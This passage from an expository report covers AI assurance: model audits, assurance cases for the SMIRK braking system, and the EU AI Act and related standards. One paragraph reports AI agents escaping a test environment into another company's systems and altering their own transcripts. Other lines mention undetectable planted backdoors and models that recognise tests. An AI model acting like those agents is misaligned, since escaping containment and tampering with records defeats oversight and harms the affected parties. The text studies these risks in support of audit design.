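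The risks are serious for large language models. Their weights can be a company's most valuable trade secret, and a thief who copies them has the whole product and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Each auditor with a copy is another place it could be stolen from. Casper and colleagues respond that developers can let auditors analyse the model through a controlled interface or on the company's premises, backed by legal agreements. This solves much of the security problem, but the developer then controls the computers the auditor uses, so the auditor needs a way to confirm that the model on them is the one customers use. The security objection is weaker for a pedestrian detector, because the manufacturer already puts a copy of the network in every car it sells.

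Auditors sometimes get far less than this. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. They could not query the main model involved or examine its internal activity. The agents had also looked for ways to alter their transcripts, and the investigators found successful alterations, all small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. Henry concludes that the failure to examine the model's internals does not mean they could not have been examined. That is fair, though it is uncertain how much current tools would have revealed about such a long and complicated episode.

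*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some learning methods no feasible inspection can find certain planted behaviour, even with unlimited access to the model. This makes trustworthy records of who trained a model valuable.

### What an inspection clause could require

A standard for pedestrian detectors could already include a clause on robustness. For every test image that the detector classifies correctly, the assessor would use a verifier to search for a proof of robustness or a counterexample at a noise level set by the standard. At 100 seconds per image, a set the size of Hawkins's 52,000 images would take one machine about 60 days, or sixty machines about one day. The clause should count a timeout as a failure to prove robustness, and it should require a second verifier to confirm the result and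 the assessor to check that any counterexample also causes a misclassification when the network runs on the car's own chip.

Attempts to verify a full-size detector might mostly time out today. To meet a high minimum for the proven share, the manufacturer could switch to a smaller network that is easier to verify but might miss more pedestrians. The committee would do better to require the manufacturer to report the proven share than to set a high minimum, at least until it knows how such a minimum affects detection.

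The clause could require more of the ordinary code around the network, such as machine-checked proofs that the code has no memory errors and never commands braking unless the detection has passed every check. A program can check the proofs, but the assessor would have to read the statement of each property, because a proof of the wrong property is useless.

An assessor can search a language model for unwanted behaviours but cannot certify that it has none. The clause could require that the assessor get access to the weights and training records, on the developer's computers if necessary, and report which behaviours they looked for and how. EU law already gives notified bodies a conditional right to see a high-risk system's parameters, but this is of little use to assessors who lack the skill to analyse them.

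The auditing experiment suggests a way to measure that skill. Someone other than the assessor could plant known behaviours in some copies of the model and mix those copies with unaltered ones. Suppose the assessor finds eight of ten planted behaviours and raises no false alarms. If there was a 10 per cent chance that the real model had a similar hidden behaviour, searching it and finding nothing lowers that chance to about 2 per cent. The remaining risk would be higher if behaviours that emerge by accident are harder to find than planted ones, and nobody yet knows how much harder they are.

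## Assurance cases that combine process and artifact evidence

An assessor of a pedestrian detector may receive training logs, data checks, test scores and perhaps a proof about how it behaves in haze. None of these alone shows that the detector is safe, and they can't simply be added up because they take different forms. An assurance case is the developer's written explanation of why the evidence as a whole is enough. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition that ties the case to one use of the system in one setting, so a case for a quiet rural road does not cover the same car in a city.

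The case consists of claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the detector misses at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres". Evidence is a measurement or a record. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting a large claim into smaller ones. Engineers often draw it as a tree of boxes and arrows. A very short one for SMIRK, the open braking system, might be:

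- SMIRK's pedestrian recognition is safe enough for a rural road in clear daylight, because
  - the limits on missed pedestrians and false detections are strict enough (evidence: the hazard analysis and a formal inspection of the requirements);
  - the software meets those limits (evidence: test results on figures absent from the training images);
  - the test results are trustworthy (evidence: the testers took no part in training, and the public code history shows which version they tested);
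  - the whole car brakes when it should (evidence: 38 simulated scenarios).

The test results and the scenarios are artifact evidence, and the rest is process evidence.

The committee that writes a prescriptive standard has in effect made the safety argument in advance, often without writing it down. In 2013, Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid compared assurance cases with prescriptive guidelines by applying each to the software for an aircraft's wheel brakes. They concluded that the two approaches complement each other. Even a developer who follows a prescriptive standard benefits from an argument that explains how the resulting evidence supports the safety of the particular software.

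Artifact evidence also depends on process evidence. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* gives the example of a company that tracks its software versions carelessly. The company may have tested the wrong version or compared the results with the wrong answers, so an excellent test result is no longer a good reason to trust the product, even though the careless tracking does not show that the software is faulty.

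### What a good process adds to a test

Suppose that a braking system is either good or bad. A good one fails once in a million demands (occasions when it has to brake), and a bad one fails once in a thousand. The system then passes 3,000 realistic tests without a failure. A good system would do this 99.7 per cent of the time and a bad one about 5 per cent of the time. If $b$ is the probability, before the tests, that the system is bad, Bayes' theorem gives the probability afterwards:

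$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{no failures}) = \frac{b\,(0.999)^{3000}}{b\,(0.999)^{3000} + (1-b)\,(0.999999)^{3000}}$$

If the process evidence makes good and bad equally likely, $b$ is 0.5 and the result is about 4.7 per cent. If it makes the system 90 per cent likely to be good, $b$ is 0.1 and the result is about 0.6 per cent. A team that started from even odds would need about 2,200 more failure-free tests to reach 0.6 per cent. But without any tests, the good process would leave a 10 per cent chance that the system is bad.

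The same arithmetic shows how doubt about the testing process weakens strong test results. If the odds are again even at the start, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the testers used a different version, which would have passed anyway, then after 3,000 successes the chance that the system is bad is 8.9 per cent instead of 4.7. More tests of the same kind can never bring it below about 4.8 per cent, because they don't check which version is being tested. Comparing the tested file with the one in the car would rule out a mix-up in seconds.

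Choosing $b$ is the hard part. The best source would be the track record of earlier products made the same way, but neural networks rarely have one. The usual substitute is expert opinion. Graydon describes an exercise in which twelve experts estimated the failure rate of a sample system, discussed it and revised their estimates. Three remained doubtful and gave it a very high rate. The average estimates of the other nine differed by a factor of a hundred or more. With that much disagreement, a developer could find an expert to support almost any value of $b$.

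Researchers at City, University of London, and elsewhere have developed conservative Bayesian methods to limit this problem. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that the system fails no more than once in a million demands. The method then finds the worst result across all distributions of failure rates that fit this belief.

In this example, the worst case is a system that fails about once in 2,900 demands, which has roughly a one in three chance of passing all 3,000 tests. A much less reliable system would almost certainly have failed a test, while one only slightly worse than the target would do little harm. If the assessor assigns the remaining 10 per cent of belief to the worst case, the chance of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 70,000. The simpler calculation, with only two kinds of system, gives about 1 in 150,000. The conservative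 figure is safer to rely on, but the assessor still has to justify the 90 per cent, and the tests have to resemble real use.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is a University of York procedure for building an assurance case for a component trained on labelled examples before deployment. Each stage produces part of the argument, and Hawkins and colleagues supply a template for each part. If a stage gives a bad result, the team may have to return to an earlier one.

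In the first stage, the team decides what the rest of the system needs from the component, without mentioning neural networks. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing. The requirement can be weaker if a radar or a person would catch the component's errors, but the team has to allow for people's tendency to trust a machine too much.

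In the second stage, engineers turn this need into measurable requirements for the model's performance and its robustness to changes in the input. A simple accuracy score can hide which errors are dangerous. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is much worse than misreading it as 30, but each counts as one error. Experts then review the requirements, or simulate a component that meets them, to check that the system would be safe.

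The third stage covers data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting kidney failure that doctors would use for both men and women, although 93.6 per cent of its training data came from men. They also cite a study in which three specialists labelled eye images, first by majority vote and then by settling their disagreements. The change in labels reduced the same model's errors by 30 per cent. The team divides its data into separate sets for development, internal tests and final verification.

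In the fourth stage, the team trains the model and checks it on the internal test data. In the fifth, they verify the model on data that had no influence on its training, sometimes with formal proofs as well. In the sixth, engineers install the model in the complete system and test it there.

In the templates, the claim that the model meets its requirements rests on the verification results. The templates attach arguments about how the team managed its data and trained the model to this claim, as reasons to trust those results. ISO 26262 uses process evidence less precisely, because an ASIL calls for a long list of methods without stating which claim about the product each one supports.

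AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements it receives from the wider system are correct, and leaves the system's safety case to justify them. A team can therefore complete all six stages even if the limit on missed pedestrians is far too lax.

### What the SMIRK case contains

A weakness of SMIRK's safety case is that its accuracy requirement was not calculated from an acceptable rate of injuries. Borg and colleagues require the detector to identify pedestrians with 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres. They took the figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance of how to word a requirement, and they checked in simulation that it worked for SMIRK.

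They generated the data by script. Each of eight animated figures crosses or walks along the road in 616 combinations of speed, angle and position, which gives 4,928 scenarios. Another 100 scenarios contain a plain shape, such as a cone or a cube, that should not trigger braking. The mix of ages and sexes roughly follows that of pedestrians killed in Sweden, with extra women to reduce the risk of bias. The final verification set has 208,884 images, and its three figures (a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker) appear nowhere in the training data. These are the main results:

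| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

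The detector alone made too many false detections. The second network, which rejects images that do not resemble the training data, solved this problem and rejected every plain shape. But it also rejected real pedestrians, adding 2,762 misses, all of them within 50 metres. Most were images of the construction worker. SMIRK missed him in 2,600 images, up from 54 and nearly 4 per cent of his total, but missed the woman in only 87, up from 74. He presumably looks less like the three figures in the training images than she does. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it ignores that object in every later frame, so one mistake can prevent the car from braking at all.

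The overall miss rate stayed below 7 per cent, so SMIRK passed. AMLAS requires a log of predictable errors, and SMIRK's covers partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the anomaly detector's poor results at close range. It does not mention the construction worker. (SMIRK did brake for him in all four of the full-system scenarios in which he appeared.)

The last row of the table contains an inconsistency. The written requirement allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian in more than one frame in at most 1 per cent of five-frame sequences, but the test report allows this in 3 per cent. The complete system did so in 2.3 per cent, which meets the test report's limit but not the requirement's. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

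The tests of the whole car covered 25 pedestrian scenarios out of 2,430 possible combinations, chosen so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. This counts as a pass because the requirement is to start braking, not to avoid the collision. In the 13 scenarios with plain shapes, SMIRK never braked.

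Borg and colleagues acknowledge limits in their evidence. The simulator contains only what engineers put in it, so SMIRK was tested on few of the objects that a real detector might mistake for a person. All the simulated pedestrians have the same radar signature, and more realistic signatures might have changed the results. The case also leaves out deliberate attacks. Some of the companies involved feared legal liability, so the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues admit that this weakens their work. An assessor of a commercial product should not accept such a gap, because the record is part of the process evidence.

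Even so, the case shows the value of publishing the whole argument. A certificate would have shown only that SMIRK passed. Because the requirements, results and reasoning are public, an outsider can find SMIRK's failures to detect the construction worker and the conflicting limits within a few hours.

### UL 4600 and the UN regulation

ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an assurance argument about the AI in a vehicle, while UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, calls for a safety case for the whole autonomous product. UL 4600 is meant for vehicles and other machines that operate without human supervision. It contains long lists of hazards, design problems and common mistakes that the developer must consider, but it does not prescribe a design, a set of road tests or a maximum crash rate. It requires an independent assessment of the safety case. Developers must also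 choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during use that can show that a claim in the case is false. For example, if a claim relies on the car keeping two seconds behind other traffic, the developer can count how often it gets closer.

The United Nations has now built a regulation around the same idea. UN Regulation No. 185 covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving while they are switched on. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that such a system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The regulation combines four kinds of assurance:

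| Part | What the manufacturer does | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Submits to an audit of how it manages safety over the system's whole life | Process |
| Tests | Tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and shows that the test environments are credible | Artifact |
| Safety case | Argues that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Argument that combines both |
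| In-service monitoring | Records and reports how the vehicles perform on the road | Artifact |

The drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. This approach is nearly the opposite of NHTSA's braking rule. It gives manufacturers room to use new technology, but it makes the result depend heavily on how well each national authority assesses a safety case.

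The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted it on 24 June, and UN News expected it to take effect in about a month. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of the parties to the treaty do so. The UN Secretary-General received the text on 28 July, so the regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027. This fits the January date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

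Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has similar content for countries under a different treaty. It takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, may add a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

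Governments are already discussing changes. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper from September 2026 which found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment, and vice versa. In October, Japan asked for a review of end-to-end systems because investigators may be unable to reproduce a black-box network's decision or find the cause of a crash. The Netherlands proposed to cover AI through an audited management system, which would avoid AI-specific product tests and new approvals for updated models. That would make updates cheaper, but an audit of the company cannot show which pedestrians a retrained network fails to detect.

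Monitoring could provide some of the missing artifact evidence. Serious crashes are too rare to reveal a problem quickly, so the European Commission has examined warning signs such as a short distance to the vehicle ahead. It used recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance measure would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving 88 per cent of the time. Automated cars may crash for different reasons, so regulators would need to check that the measure also works for them.

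### Objections to assurance cases

A developer who has to argue that a product is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. The fleet had a recent safety case. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the case had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

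In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice, along with cases that developers write after the design is finished and cases that are mere paperwork. Hawkins proposes a method in which engineers actively look for ways the system might be unsafe. Graydon describes a similar approach, in which reviewers list the reasons to doubt a claim and record how many they have eliminated, such as three out of four. This is an improvement, but the score can mislead, because a team can eliminate every doubt on its list and still be wrong if nobody thought of the most important one.

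Critics also complain that some arguments cannot be refuted. For example, no test result could disprove a developer's claim to have given "adequate consideration" to children. An assessor should reject such claims and ask for a measurable limit and a statement of which results would make the developer withdraw the claim. SMIRK's five-frame requirement is a good model because it is worded precisely enough to reveal the conflict with the test report.

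Critics also complain that nobody can say how much confidence a finished case deserves. Graydon examined five ways of describing confidence and found none that suited every purpose. In one scheme, engineers give each claim a level from 1 to 4 and use tables to combine them, but its inventor offered no evidence that the tables were sound. Other schemes calculate a probability for the whole case, but experts have to guess most of the inputs. It seems better to calculate probabilities where there are data, as with the 3,000 tests, and to describe the rest in words. Prescriptive standards have the same problem, since nobody knows how much confidence an ASIL D certificate deserves.

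The most serious objection is that assessors may lack the skill to challenge the argument. SMIRK has one task, one road and at most one pedestrian, yet its case has 34 items of evidence. Its developers found that newcomers struggled even with the definition of a false detection. The developers of a commercial system will nearly always know more about it than the assessor.

Standard templates make omissions easier to spot, although a developer can fill one in without much thought. Governments set up a workshop in October 2026 to share experience in applying Regulation No. 185, which should help their authorities interpret it consistently. They could also test their assessors on safety cases with deliberate flaws, much as they could test them on models with planted behaviours. An authority whose assessors miss most of the flaws should rely more on tests with fixed limits, which need less judgement.

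## AI management-system standards and the EU AI Act

An assurance case covers one system in one use, whereas a management-system standard covers the organisation that makes or uses these systems, including its policies, roles, risk procedures and records. The best-known such standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to have a management system, but the European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for showing compliance and asked for a different standard.

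### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of an organisation

The organisation first chooses the scope, meaning the activities and AI systems that its management system will cover. A supplier could include the department that trains its pedestrian detector but leave out the one that makes its driver-monitoring camera. Buyers therefore need to check the scope on the certificate.

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same headings as in ISO 9001 and other ISO management-system standards:

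| Clause | What the organisation must do | What a supplier of pedestrian detectors might do |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out whom its AI affects and set the scope | List carmakers, drivers and pedestrians |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility | Name the person who can stop a release |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and effects on people, choose measures and set objectives | Ask whether the detector misses wheelchair users more often |
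| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents | Train the people who label images |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | Reassess the risks when the camera changes |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and report to top management | Check that testers followed the test plan |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and their causes | Find out how a faulty version got released |

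Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, which are measures for dealing with risks, under nine headings such as data, the life cycle of AI systems and relations with suppliers. One control requires the organisation to document how it verifies and validates its AI systems and by what criteria. Another requires it to set requirements for data quality and ensure that its data meet them.

An organisation does not have to adopt every control in Annex A. It compares its chosen measures with the annex and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. For example, a bank that only uses purchased AI could exclude some development controls, but a supplier that trains its own detector would struggle to justify excluding the data controls.

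Neither the clauses nor the controls set an accuracy limit. The organisation decides which risks it will accept, and the auditor checks whether it made that decision systematically and acted on it.

### What the auditor sees

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, divides the initial audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the documents and checks whether the organisation is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff, watches them work and samples their records to see whether the system operates as the documents describe. The organisation must correct any major failure before it gets a certificate, but for a minor failure it needs only an acceptable plan to correct it. The certificate lasts three years. The auditor returns for a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, usually to check only part of the system,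 and does a fuller audit before renewal.

Certification bodies at first issued ISO/IEC 42001 certificates under these general rules. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, added rules specific to AI. It sets out what auditors need to know about AI and how certification bodies should calculate the time an audit needs. The audit is still not a test of the model, but auditors need expertise even to review records. An auditor who knows little about machine learning might accept a log showing that the team put neighbouring frames of one video into both the training and the test data, because the team followed its written procedure.

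Suppose a certified company sold SMIRK, the simulated braking system, commercially. An auditor might choose the latest release and ask for its risk assessment, test criteria, test report and approval. An auditor who compared the written requirements with the test report would find different limits on repeated misses. The auditor might also ask how the team compiles its log of predictable errors, and so learn why the log omits the construction worker whom SMIRK often missed.

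A buyer would not learn from the certificate how many pedestrians SMIRK misses, though. SMIRK missed far more pedestrians with its anomaly detector than without it but met its limit either way, so a company that followed the same procedures could get the same certificate with either version. The company could also have chosen a laxer limit if its own criteria for acceptable risk allowed it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 reflects this limitation by forbidding companies to put the certification mark on a product or use it in any way that suggests the product conforms.

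Certifying the organisation has the advantage that the certificate outlasts any one network. Whether the certified procedures reduce harm has to be tested, and the evidence from workplace safety certificates is mixed.

### When regulating management makes sense

The best argument for this approach comes from research on regulation in general. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer describe three stages at which a government can intervene in a company's work. It can require the company to plan, prescribe the technology it uses or limit the harm that results. The best choice depends on whether the government can measure the results and on how much companies differ:

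| | The government can measure results | The government cannot easily measure results |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are similar | Prescribe the technology or limit the results | Prescribe the technology |
| Companies differ | Limit the results | Require planning and management |

In food safety, for example, dangerous bacteria may be present in only a few packages out of thousands, so an inspector who tests samples can easily miss them. A fish processor and a juice maker also need different precautions, which makes it hard to write one technical rule for both. US rules instead require companies like these to work out where contamination could occur, introduce controls at those points, monitor them and keep records.

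Coglianese and Lazer argue that companies usually know more about their own production than the government does. A company that writes its own plan can use that knowledge to find cheaper or more effective precautions, and its staff may be more willing to follow rules they helped to write. But a company can also write a plan and change little, especially if the precautions cost money and mainly benefit other people, so the government still has to judge whether the plan is good and whether the company follows it.

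Coglianese and Colton Crum apply this theory to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025). They would let companies develop AI in new directions but require them to keep looking for and managing risks, under continued human oversight. They compare this to a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects passers-by only while somebody holds it. They think AI systems are too varied and change too fast for guardrails, which are fixed barriers.

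This argument is strong for a program that ranks job applicants. Its mistakes are hard to count because an employer rarely learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job, and different employers use the program differently. The argument is weaker for a pedestrian detector, because a tester can count missed pedestrians. By Coglianese and Lazer's own reasoning, a government should then consider limiting the miss rate directly. The case for regulating management is stronger again for harms too rare to measure in tests, such as deaths.

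### Why the Commission wanted a different standard

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Articles 9 to 15 concern the system, including its data, accuracy and robustness. Article 17 requires a quality management system from the provider, the company that puts the AI system on the market under its own name.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains why existing international standards do not fit these requirements well. The researchers, whose views are not an official position, argue that such standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For instance, a supplier concerned with its own objectives might rate a failure to detect a pedestrian by the likely cost of a recall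 rather than by the harm to the pedestrian. The researchers therefore want standards for the Act to add a "system and product-centric view".

ISO/IEC 42001 does require organisations to assess how their AI could affect individuals and society, but each organisation decides how much weight to give the assessment. The European Commission gives a similar reason for not adopting ISO/IEC 42001: the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires.

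The JRC brief states that a standard may be unable to set accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. It calls for rules that make providers show that the ones they chose are suitable, not for a fixed limit on errors. For risk management, it recommends that providers prove by testing that their protective measures work. For data, it recommends that standards specify methods for checking that a data set is representative, correct and complete. Standards written this way would produce more artifact evidence than ISO/IEC 42001. They would still be closer to ISO/PAS 8800, under which each carmaker justifies its own numbers, than to a test with a common pass mark.

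### EN 18286 and what it lets a provider presume

The Commission's request led to EN 18286:2026, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the first standard published to support the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links it especially to Article 17.

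Article 17 of the EU AI Act lists what the quality management system of a provider of high-risk AI systems must contain. The provider needs a strategy for complying with the law and written procedures for designing and testing the system, managing its data, monitoring it after sale, reporting serious incidents and keeping records. The provider must also specify which staff are responsible for what.

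The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 treats "quality" as compliance with everything the Act requires of providers, so pleasing customers or following company policy is not enough. Providers must ensure that their systems satisfy Articles 9 to 15, which ties the procedures to the product more closely than ISO/IEC 42001 does. The draft covers verification and validation, data management and changes to AI systems. It also has a table matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so companies certified to that standard can reuse some of their work. Medical device manufacturers can add the new procedures to their existing quality systems.

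EN 18286 is a process-based standard. A provider meets it by establishing and following procedures, including testing procedures. Other documents set the requirements for accuracy and data quality.

EN 18286 became a harmonised standard when the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the citation to 14 October 2026 and identifies the legal act as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced it on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

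Citation creates a presumption of conformity. Normally a provider has to show that it complies with the law, but the European Commission explains that if the provider follows a harmonised standard, the authorities have to prove that it does not comply. The presumption extends only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. Under EN 18286, the provider's quality management system is presumed to satisfy Article 17, as far as the standard covers that article. The presumption does not extend to the AI system's accuracy or robustness, or to the quality of its training data.

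The Act's wording leaves some doubt about whether the presumption of conformity covers even Article 17. Article 40 creates the presumption for high-risk systems but ties it to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and the European Commission's standardisation request similarly refers to Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 is in the next section, which contains the duties of providers and others. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left that part of Article 40 unchanged, but it requires the Commission to request standards that support a presumption for both sections. The EU institutions therefore seem to intend the presumption to cover Article 17, though a court might have to decide.

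### The missing product standards

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, and only quality management has one. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated on 21 October 2026, lists the rest as still under development. They include these three areas:

| Area | Draft standard | What the JRC researchers want it to do |
|---|---|---|
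| Accuracy | prEN 18229-2 | Make providers justify their measures and thresholds, and measure accuracy reliably |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Specify the conditions under which providers test how well a system copes with errors and faults |
| Data | prEN 18284 | Specify how to choose and justify measures of data quality |

Standards for risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and conformity assessment are also missing.

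The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. Quality management was probably the easiest area to finish first, because committees could build on decades of experience with ISO 9001. For accuracy, however, they have to find rules that make sense for a tumour detector, a hiring program and a face-recognition system. The JRC researchers also reported that committees often struggled to agree even on what a new standard should cover.

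Public scrutiny of this work has also been limited. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency in how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness is especially important for the missing standards because the choice of accuracy measure can determine which errors a provider has to report.

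If the standards remain delayed, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", which are its own technical rules and also create a presumption of conformity. Providers can comply without either, but then they have to show that they meet the Act's generally worded requirements, such as the "appropriate" level of accuracy in Article 15.

### Two ways to assess a high-risk system

The Act has two assessment procedures of its own. Under internal control, described in Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 and examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. It also checks that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation, then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. No outside body has to examine the system before it goes on sale, although authorities can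 investigate it later.

Internal control still produces some artifact evidence. The technical documentation must include test results, and Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. A buyer can therefore learn the system's declared accuracy, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show, although the provider chooses the metrics and runs the tests itself.

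Annex VII brings in a notified body, the kind of assessor that audited the implant maker PIP. This body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. Its powers increase in steps:

| What the notified body wants | When it can have it |
|---|---|
| The training, validation and test data | Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires; the provider may give access remotely |
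| More evidence or more tests from the provider | When it needs them to assess the system properly |
| Its own tests | When the provider's tests do not satisfy it, in which case it must carry out adequate tests itself |
| The trained model, including its parameters | When it needs them to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means without success, and makes a reasoned request |

If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, valid for up to four years for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and up to five for regulated products. The body also carries out periodic audits and may retest the system during them. If the training data fail the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before reapplying.

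The assessor's duty to test is stronger than anything the law required of PIP's auditor, but it applies only if the assessor finds fault with the provider's tests. An assessor may be satisfied too easily or, even with care, may not realise that the provider tested the detector on mannequins resembling those in its training images.

Under the rule on parameters, a notified body may inspect the model only as a last resort. This protects trade secrets, and it is reasonable for a simple system whose behaviour a tester can measure. It makes less sense for a model that may recognise tests, because good results may be misleading and could still make it harder to argue that other means have failed. The notified body would do better to explain in its request why it could not answer its question with any behavioural test.

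### Which systems take which route

A system is high-risk under the Act if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, law enforcement or biometric identification. It is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires third-party assessment of that product. The rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for products. The 2026 regulation postponed both dates, citing the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

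| System | Example | Assessment | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | Software that ranks job applicants | Internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics | Software that identifies people on camera | Internal control or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
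| Products in Section A of Annex I | A tumour detector sold as a medical device | The procedure in the product's own law, with the Act's requirements added | 2 August 2028 |
| Products in Section B of Annex I | A pedestrian detector in a car | The product's own law; very little of the Act applies directly | Depends on the product's law |

Biometrics is the only use in Annex III that can require a notified body. A hiring program could therefore go on sale without any outsider having examined it, and then reject thousands of qualified people. Coglianese and Lazer's argument is strongest for this kind of AI, but it depends on somebody checking the company's plans. Under internal control, nobody has to check them until an authority decides to investigate.

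The notified body that assesses the tumour detector as a medical device also checks it against the Act's requirements. The 2026 regulation gives that body the powers in the table above to see data, demand tests and, as a last resort, obtain the model. The regulation also applies the Act's rules on auditing the quality management system before and after certification. Notified bodies already approved under a product law can assess AI for now if they meet conditions on independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

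Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. The 2026 regulation keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for the AI system. EN 18286 cannot satisfy this condition because it covers only the provider's quality management. Standards on accuracy, robustness and data are still missing. Once they exist, some product manufacturers and some providers of biometric systems will be able to assess themselves. If those standards let each provider choose its own thresholds, these companies will be able to avoid outside assessment without having to meet a common limit.

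The Act's assessment procedures do not apply to a car's pedestrian detector, because vehicles, aircraft and trains are in Section B. The EU is supposed to add requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 to the laws for those products over time, as EASA has begun to do for aviation. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into Section B and obliges the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

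A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning in use, changes do not require a new assessment when the provider planned them in advance and described them in the original documentation. An assessor who approves such a plan is approving networks that do not exist yet, so the plan should at least include the tests each new version has to pass.

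If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the Act's new rules start, it can generally keep selling that model without a new assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. The Act's explanation of this exemption does not mention retraining. If authorities decide that new weights are not a significant design change, a provider could keep replacing the network in an old product without showing that the new one meets the Act's requirements.

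## General-purpose models, which have no single function to certify

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, can draft a contract, write a program or operate a computer for hours as an agent. Functional safety fits such a model poorly. Engineers who analyse SMIRK can start from one function, braking for pedestrians, and one operational design domain, a rural road in clear daylight, and ask what happens if the function fails there. A language model has no single intended function and no stated conditions of use. Its developer can't finish a list of hazards, because customers keep finding new uses for it.

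### The same weights in different settings

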